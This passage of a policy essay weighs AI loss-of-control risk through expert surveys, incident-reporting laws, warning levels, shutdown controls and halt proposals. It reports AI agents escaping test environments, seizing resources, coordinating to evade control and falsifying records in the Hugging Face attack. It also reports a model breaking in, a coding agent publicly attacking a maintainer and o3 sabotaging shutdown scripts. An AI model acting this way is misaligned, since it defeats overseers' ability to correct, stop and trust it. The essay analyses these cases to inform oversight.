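Most published estimates cover more than a permanent loss of control without a warning shot. People in the field often quote their p(doom), a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Those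 figures could include a war or an engineered pandemic in which the AI did what someone told it to do. Grey and Segerie list estimates from Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, some of which predate 2025.

In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade above 10%, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). His estimate is more specific, with a clear outcome and a deadline, but it leaves out a permanent loss of control in which people survive.

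The best-known survey, from 2023, asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean was 50.5%. People who choose to attend a talk about AI risk are not a random sample, and surveys of researchers can have a milder form of the same selection bias.

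*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. Almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. But the models had probably learned from what people have written, including the published polls, so their answers are not independent evidence.

The most useful recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, separates slow from rapid AI progress. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, experts on its panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Their median answers follow.

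| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same survey offers some evidence about v. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035, which puts the experts' chance of one by then at roughly 31%. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which may reveal little about whether an AI would resist human control. But a warning can be far less destructive than this, like the Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody.

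*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that more than half of the American national security practitioners surveyed put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable. This result is not a probability, because someone who estimated the risk at 1% and would accept 0.5% counts the same as someone who estimated 50% and would accept 10%. The foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to this path. It reports that the practitioners couldn't agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. The survey closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

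### How much comfort can sceptics offer?

In the 2023 survey, at least half of the researchers put the risk at 5% or less. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. They suspected that a few powerful voices were steering public debate towards extreme promises and threats, and wanted to find out whether those voices were representative. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

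That is good evidence against the idea that most researchers expect disaster. But it doesn't show how likely they think one is, since someone could see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still expect the benefits to be greater. The researchers also answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models came into wide use.

Some forecasters in the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity, which implies a high w in the breakdown. They may be right about deaths on that scale, since a visible catastrophe would probably take time to grow. Their argument is weaker for an escape that harms nobody until after the point of no return.

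Estimating the probability of this path from these surveys requires guessing how much of the danger comes from losing control. If half of the panel's 10% does, the probability would be 5% by 2100 given rapid progress, plus some allowance for a takeover that leaves most people alive. Hubinger evidently thinks the danger is greater and will come sooner. A few percent seems a defensible low estimate if AI keeps improving quickly, but not if progress stalls. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough for governments to treat it as a security priority.

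### Would reporting laws reveal the next warning?

The most direct way to raise n is to require companies to disclose incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

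A shorter deadline helps little when a company is slow to notice the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in that one of its models carried out in January 2026. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have saved 12 days.

The definition of an incident matters more. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that most of California's triggers require confirmed harm. For instance, the escape of a model's weights from the company qualifies only if it results in death, injury or property damage. This is a serious gap for loss of control, because the harm may come years after the copies have spread. One trigger, a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls, doesn't require harm. Even so, state officials judged that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold.

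California's law also assesses each incident separately, so ten small break-ins with the same cause may never have to be reported. European financial regulators already require banks to assess computer failures together if they share a cause. Gomez and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, and escalating immediately whenever weights escape or a developer loses control, whatever the harm so far. They took the second idea from the World Health Organization, which countries must notify of even a single case of smallpox.

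Gomez and colleagues then applied their rules to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to a milder alert, and three to no action. One of the alerts concerned an unidentified coding agent that had researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its contribution. The test is useful for checking whether the rules make sense, but the researchers chose the cases and judged the results themselves.

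Under-reporting is the main weakness of any such law. Developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it. In the earlier example of a company that noticed odd behaviour, a proper investigation cost $1 billion, a thousand times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. Somani and colleagues recommend protecting employees who report problems. This would help because a company can't easily keep an incident quiet if any engineer can safely disclose it.

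Outside auditors could find incidents that a company has missed or concealed. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. If people had 16 months from OpenAI's announcement in July 2026, their time would run out in November 2027, before the audits begin. Annual audits are also infrequent for this technology, because if capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between audits.

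### Who should investigate?

Deciding whether an incident was a warning takes more than a report that it happened. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish what the agent was trying to do, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to trace the behaviour back to the training that produced it and check whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

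Investigators would need enough access to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR got much less access than this when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The main weakness is that a company can refuse an investigation or set terms that exclude the most important questions. Speed is also a problem. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first. That seems worth doing even if some findings turn out to be wrong, because people may otherwise spend that time arguing without any.

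### One attack on a scale from 0 to 5

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed warning levels for loss of control, much like those some countries use for terrorism. The levels depend on seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the levels in February 2026 and took no position on which one applied at the time. The Hugging Face attack is a good test of how the levels would work in practice.

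| Level | Main criteria | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators seen anywhere | No |
| 1 | Indicators seen only in research or controlled tests | Yes, if being in a test is what counts |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use | Yes, if having a real victim is what counts |
| 3 | Repeated incidents in real use, or two indicators in one system | Yes, because the agents took resources and coordinated to get round human control |
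| 4 | Widespread incidents, three indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Arguably, because agents also tried to falsify records and stole private code |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale | No, because people regained control |

A reasonable person could therefore put the attack anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4. The level depends largely on whether deceiving an automated scorer counts as deception, which the institute defines as producing false beliefs in humans. It's also unclear whether Level 4 requires all of its criteria or only some. Level 3 seems the best fit, but a company that wanted to continue its work could make a case for Level 1.

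The levels would have been of little use in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the alert and a grade could have helped most. The agents were still in a test, so the natural grade was Level 1, which the institute labels "low". A rule based on what the agents could reach, rather than on whether they were in a test, would have been more useful.

An AI that behaved perfectly until it could take control would be an even harder case, because the levels rise with visible misbehaviour and would stay at 0. On the related problem of timing, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the systems concerned may already be in use on a large scale by Level 4.

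### Deciding in advance what to do

Tying a threshold to a particular action can raise h, because people then don't have to debate their response during the emergency. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation rules and rehearse them. A company might commit to stopping a run whenever an agent gains administrator access outside its test environment, and name someone who can stop it at any hour.

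False alarms make such rules disruptive. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which five are serious. A rule that catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce about 54 alarms, only four or five of them real. The company would have to stop work about once a week, and its staff would soon be tempted to ignore the rule. It could instead pause one agent after a weak signal and a whole training run after a strong one, but people would still have to believe the strong signal.

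People can also move a threshold once a system has reached it. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people thought the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, but many people dismissed the tests as contrived. Nobody in 2010 had specified how realistic a test would have to be. A written threshold with an outside judge would be harder to move than an informal expectation, though a government or company could still change it.

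Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes deciding in advance what counts as an incident. A developer would first write a "national security case", a structured argument that its system doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate containment, then investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

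Suppose a developer claims that its agents can't reach the internet from their test environment. If an agent gets online, even just to read a weather forecast, the claim is false and the developer must report it. Nuclear regulation works similarly. In 2024, a plant in Connecticut notified the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a backup containment system had been out of action for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown.

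Ortega acknowledges two large weaknesses in the proposal. It covers only systems released to the public, which would exclude the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It also rewards developers for making as few claims as possible, since a company that makes no claims has nothing to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require certain broad claims. Extending the rules to internal use seems just as important, because the most capable models are inside the companies.

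A regulator can learn of an incident quickly and still take years to fix the problem. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a research programme that led to new fire rules in 1980. An AI agency that took as long would miss a 16-month deadline by more than three years, even if it learned of the incident within a day. The power to order temporary measures would help, though the agency might order the wrong ones.

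Emergency planners need to understand what they are planning for. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises that included elements of a loss-of-control incident and found a gap in knowledge about the consequences. Rehearsals can narrow that gap, but they prepare people for the scenario the organisers thought of. A plan for an obvious cyberattack might not help officials who face an AI that is still cooperating.

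The largest response would be to slow AI development itself, which would allow more time for every other measure. But *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that the tools to do this deliberately don't yet exist. The forecasting panel gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030, but that wouldn't affect models still in testing.

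### Making an escape reversible

Measures that lower r have an advantage over those that raise h because they can work even without a warning. For example, a reliable way to shut an AI down helps even if its developer has only just become suspicious.

Shutdown controls should be beyond the model's reach. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment in which Palisade Research gave models a task and then tried to shut down the environment midway through. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced sabotage but didn't eliminate it in every model. The experiment is better evidence about where to put shutdown controls than about whether models act to preserve themselves, since o3 may only have been trying to finish its task.

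Developers should also test their shutdown systems, as the failure at OpenAI in September showed. But even 30 successful drills in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%, by the rule of thumb for repeated tests. A drill with a cooperative model is also weak evidence about whether the system would stop a model that has spent weeks looking for a way around it. Teams that deliberately attack the controls would provide a harder test. Even a well-tested shutdown system would not reach copies already outside the company, and the last resorts against those copies are much more destructive.

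Limiting dependence on AI would keep a shutdown affordable. By the earlier figures, if switching off an AI would cost $10 trillion instead of $100 trillion, leaders could justify it at a 1.8% chance of disaster instead of 18%. Governments could, for example, require hospitals and power companies to show that they can run for a month without a particular model. The main weakness is that organisations would have to pay for spare capacity every year, while competitors without it saved money.

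Exceptions can also weaken such limits. In their foreword to the national security survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, and Philip Reiner note that American policy still keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Yet the armed forces are adding it to the systems that detect attacks and help commanders choose a response. A president with ten minutes to make the final decision may depend heavily on what those systems report.

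### Prepare for a warning, or stop without one?

Yudkowsky and Soares think governments should halt frontier AI development now, because a clear warning may never come, and people may misread one if it does. They still want politicians to be ready to act on a warning, but they object to delaying a halt until one comes.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, turn this view into a plan. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. Under their plan, governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. This would involve monitoring the specialised chips that frontier models need. At some point governments would use the Off Switch to halt frontier development until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to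 continue, which might take decades.

The breakdown of the path shows why people disagree about this. Doubling h cut the total by a fifth, from 5% to 4%. A successful halt would prevent the path for as long as it lasted, so attempting one would lower the total more than doubling h if the attempt had more than a 20% chance of success. If v were 0.2 instead of 0.8, doubling h would cut the total by only about 4% of its value, and even a halt with a 5% chance of success would lower it more. People who expect AIs to hide until they can win therefore have good reason to favour a halt, while people who expect plenty of early failures have good reason to prepare for them. This comparison ignores the downsides of a halt and assumes that a failed attempt does no harm.

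Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and isn't a complete strategy. If a ten-year halt delayed a cure for a major disease by ten years, people would die who would otherwise have been saved. If only the most careful countries halted, less careful ones might take the lead. A halt might also require intrusive surveillance of computing. Even under their preferred plan, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of locking in bad values or institutions as medium.

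Agreement would be hard to reach too. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought it could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union could at least count missiles, but software is easy to copy and researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power.

Support for slowing AI development is easier to find than support for stopping it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that figure combines two different policies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*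 (2025) cites a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat, based partly on a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The other 62% either gave a lower chance or didn't answer, and people who are worried don't necessarily want a halt.

Preparation can become an excuse to carry on developing AI, especially if companies help to write the thresholds and expect never to reach them. It also does little good if the first clear sign of danger comes after control can no longer be regained. Politicians may lose interest during a few quiet years and cut the budget of an agency that appears to have nothing to do.

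The two sides could still build many of the same systems. A government that wants to stop tomorrow and one that wants the option of slowing down after a warning both need to know where the large computing clusters are and whether their owners are obeying an order to stop. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the danger of misalignment should want an Off Switch, because it would also help against terrorism and conflict between countries.

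Governments could also require evidence of safety before allowing further progress, as Altman and Brockman proposed in November, instead of waiting for an accident. This would not rely on v, and it would ask less of politicians than an indefinite halt. But the evidence would come partly from tests of the AI's behaviour, which a patient AI would try to pass.
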